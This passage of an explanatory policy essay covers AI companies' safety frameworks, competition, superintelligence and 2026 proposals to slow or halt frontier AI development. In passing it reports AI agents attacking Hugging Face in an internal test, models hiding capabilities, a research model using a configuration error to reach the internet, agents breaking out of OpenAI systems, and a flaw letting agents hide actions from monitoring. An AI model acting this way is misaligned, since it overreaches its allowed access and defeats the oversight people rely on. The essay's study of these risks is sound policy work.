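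Tests may also miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better tools or methods after release. Under its framework, if a model seems to be hiding what it can do, staff must assume the highest level it might plausibly have reached. These are good precautions, but the second works only if staff suspect that the model is holding back. Kasirzadeh also pointed out that several models together might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. Cooperation made the agents in the Hugging Face attack more dangerous in this way, and a developer that tests one agent at a time would miss that danger.

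### Competition and superintelligence

OpenAI may weaken its safeguards in some cases if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI reasons that once the danger exists, strict safeguards at one company may do little to reduce it. It must first confirm that the competitor has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

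These conditions make the rule much safer than a general right to match competitors. Even so, if every careful company had such a rule, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful one. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would also judge whether it had met that requirement, and would do so while losing customers.

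The frameworks also contain few commitments specific to superintelligence. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is a superhuman research scientist, with no further level for systems that outperform large groups of experts at everything. Shah and colleagues defend planning only for the next few stages, arguing that safeguards for much more powerful systems would be guesswork and that developers can learn more along the way. This is reasonable if progress is continuous and leaves time to learn. If research accelerated sharply, the next few stages could pass in months, and developers would have little time to do the work they had postponed.

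On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Beyond the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor their models. OpenAI suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

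Amodei made a different proposal the same day. He wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training or release, and he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. That would set a minimum time between generations. If the wait were added to each round of development, a six-month round would take eight or nine months, and a one-month round would take three or four. The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion far more than it would slow ordinary progress.

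### Learning from gradual deployment

OpenAI says it releases powerful systems before it fully understands them mainly because use reveals problems that nobody predicted, and also because gradual release gives society time to adapt. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI wrote that people's reactions to ChatGPT depended on how they expected AI to develop. Those who expected sudden jumps saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

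Under this approach, OpenAI says it may limit a dangerous model to trusted users or restricted settings, or release tools the AI has made while keeping the AI itself private. For example, a company could publish fixes for software flaws without releasing the model that found the flaws.

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that this works. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. With each launch, it learned more about how people try to get round refusals. It can improve quickly because these attempts are common, usually do limited damage and leave records it can study.

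Gradual deployment teaches much less about harms that are rare, hidden or impossible to undo. A company can't use trial and error to learn how to prevent engineered pandemics. It could also release several models that behaved well because none yet had the ability or opportunity to do serious harm. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, writing that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says that using more intelligent AI to align superintelligence is promising but not yet proven.

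The public can learn only from systems it can use. Companies use their best models internally first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a cautious public launch would not have prevented the attack. If AI takes over AI research, a company could go through several generations of models internally between public releases.

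## Whether development should be slowed before superintelligence

An AI system is more dangerous if it arrives in months than if it arrives in years, because people have less time to prepare. Testers have to study each model, alignment researchers have to run experiments, companies have to replace insecure equipment, and legislatures have to agree on laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

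### How speed adds to risk

Suppose that at today's pace, two years pass between the first model that shows signs of a dangerous ability and the first that could do great harm. Suppose also that preparing for that harm takes a year of work that AI can't speed up, such as building factories for protective equipment.

| Pace of AI progress | Time to prepare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 24 months | Ready 12 months early |
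| Twice as fast | 12 months | Ready just in time |
| Four times as fast | 6 months | Unprotected for 6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2.4 months | Unprotected for 9.6 months |

The dangerous model is equally capable in every row. If AI sped up preparation by the same factor as everything else, faster progress would leave nobody unprotected. The danger therefore comes from the parts of preparation that AI can't speed up, which are larger in biology than in cybersecurity.

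Alan Chan and 21 other researchers examine this problem in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

Besides the risk that AI outpaces society's ability to adapt, Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose control of AI systems. As AI takes over more of the research, people would have fewer chances to notice problems and could lose the expertise to fix them. They also warn that an intelligence explosion could remove checks on power, which work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

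Using the growth model described earlier, they calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the only bottleneck is that ideas get harder to find. It also uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the standard model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the speed-up would take nearly two years, which would still give governments little time.

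Chan and colleagues stress that none of this is certain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technological progress much if experiments and supply chains stayed slow. AI could also accelerate safety research, and checks on power could survive if many countries and companies had similar systems.

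Because of this uncertainty, they recommend preparing measures now and activating them as evidence comes in. Companies would report standard figures, such as how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do in power plants. Governments would also develop ways to slow research if necessary, including pausing particular work in data centres and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The paper doesn't set a number for this limit, which would require a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game. Ord also mentions stricter options, such as enforced pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement.

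### Continuing with safeguards

The companies' safety frameworks mostly assume that development will continue unless a particular model is too dangerous for the available safeguards. One argument for continuing is that safety researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

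This is a good argument against stopping before there is anything useful to learn. It doesn't show that development should continue at full speed once models have the problems researchers want to study. Amodei himself now thinks investing in safety is not enough unless companies also slow down.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

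He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Under his plan, training would continue, but more slowly. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

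*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law to support this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but proposes no specific values.

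Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would allow at most four to six generations a year, but it would not limit how large each improvement could be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports an objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The capability thresholds could prevent this if they were strict enough, but Amodei leaves a government agency to set them.

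Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but do little about accelerating research inside the companies.

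In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in that position might benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. The rules could still be right, but this possible benefit is a reason for someone else to write and enforce them.

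Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, likes many of Amodei's ideas but says Anthropic's lobbying contradicts them. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Whether Anthropic supports such a bill will be better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's essay.

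### Halting until alignment is solved

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. To prevent this, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades.

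Supporters of a halt argue that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's refusals, and that a failure with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. They don't think extinction has to be nearly certain to justify a halt. Many experts put the chance at around 10%, and other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, so the case for a halt depends heavily on how much one trusts them.

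The United States and China would lead the agreement, which sets limits on the total number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing AI applications, but companies couldn't train another model on that scale.

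A fixed limit on the size of training runs would become weaker as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years a permitted training run would achieve as much as one ten times larger does today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

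The main disagreement with Amodei is about how people would learn to align more capable systems. Under a halt, researchers could still study existing models, but not problems that appear only in stronger ones. Amodei expects to find and fix these problems by building gradually, while Scher and colleagues think one of them could be fatal. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if that belief were wrong.

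Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A permanent ban goes further than the MIRI proposal, which would allow superintelligence once it was safe. But a law that applied only in the United States would not stop development elsewhere.

### Opposition to slowing down

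Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If superintelligence gave one country a decisive advantage, arriving second could be very damaging. But this argument assumes that the winner could control what it had built, and winning the race would not protect a country that couldn't.

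China's state-run Global Times also objected, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety.

Some people in the industry fear regulators more than a race between AI developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut others out. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Courts, published criteria and more than one independent evaluator would make such abuse harder, though they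 could also slow the regulator down.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies paused or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026, mostly for a few weeks or less.

| When | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate |
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
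| August | Anthropic | Announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining |

Anthropic said in its February policy that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses with only a small lead might lose it without making the world safer. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause first. Anthropic's later delays show that it is still willing to slow down in some circumstances, although its policy doesn't require it to.

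OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's systems and found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of these flaws let agents move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause improved security, but 11 days is too short to solve a hard alignment problem.

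Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with known problems away from the public, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building more capable ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Diario TI reports that the company transferred dozens of technical staff to safety work, planned to add more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, except through safety work. Adding this wait to each round of development would lengthen a six-month round by about 8% and a one-month round by almost half.

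Anthropic calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. They are also small compared with the recent acceleration. A company that doubles its pace and then loses six weeks of the year still makes as much progress that year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The actual loss would be smaller, because other research can continue while pretraining is paused.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei notes that it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, but auditors could make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement that does.

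A binding law may have become more likely since the November elections. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a Democratic majority in Congress could help it pass, though Trump could still veto it.

### Rivals that don't slow down

If one company slows down alone, its competitors can overtake it. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Amodei was arguing for a slower pace. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all American companies would remove much of this problem within the United States.

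A pause by the United States alone would not bind China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He therefore wants to protect it with chip controls and stronger security against model theft, and to use part of it for safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than that, especially if it is judged by whether China could go on to advance the frontier itself.

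These estimates leave room for an American slowdown of months, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless China also slows down or the controls widen the lead. If Chinese companies partly depend on learning from American models, slower American progress might slow them too. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them build trust but would not limit development.

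### Checking that everyone complies

Countries won't slow down if they suspect others of cheating. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would check compliance mainly by tracking chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the agreement's upper limit on training computation.

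Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre, and a country could hide those people. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and legal bans. Their plan becomes less reliable if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with little computing power, which is one reason they want an agreement soon.

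A slowdown also depends on knowing what happens inside companies. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside evaluators can therefore find serious problems if companies give them access, but Mowshowitz reports that they still don't have the full employee-like access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

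Knowing what a company is doing is also not enough to judge whether its work is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that dangerous development would gain official approval by passing tests. This is a problem for any rule that lets companies continue once they pass a test, and makes a simple limit on speed or computing power more attractive.

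### Delayed benefits

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a delay. During a slowdown, people could still use existing models, and medical trials would take time anyway, but advances that require better models would come later.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to reduce that chance by about 15 points.

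By this measure, a short slowdown is much easier to justify than a long halt. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could support a one-year delay but not a 20-year one, while someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view could support both. The calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death, which it wouldn't. It also leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Correcting either problem would make a long halt easier to justify. The most uncertain part is how much a delay would reduce the risk, since that depends on how well people use the time.

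### Stored-up computing power

A pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies kept buying chips but couldn't train larger models, they would have a large stock of unused computing power when the pause ended. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, computing hardware would increase about 14-fold in two years. If researchers also kept improving algorithms, effective compute would increase about 127-fold. Companies could then advance as far in one step as they otherwise would have over several generations of models, and testers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

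Short delays avoid most of this, because hardware grows by less than a fifth in six weeks. During a longer pause, companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still need many to run existing models. Governments could also end the pause gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps or by limiting how much capabilities could increase each year.

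A halt can end gradually only if the agreement holds. If it collapsed after ten years, countries could race ahead with all the chips they had accumulated and little trust in one another. The MIRI proposal's ban on research would mean fewer new algorithms, and its monitoring would show who had the chips, but neither would remove the chips. A long halt would therefore need to limit chip production as well as training, or its collapse could cause the sudden jump in capability it was supposed to prevent.
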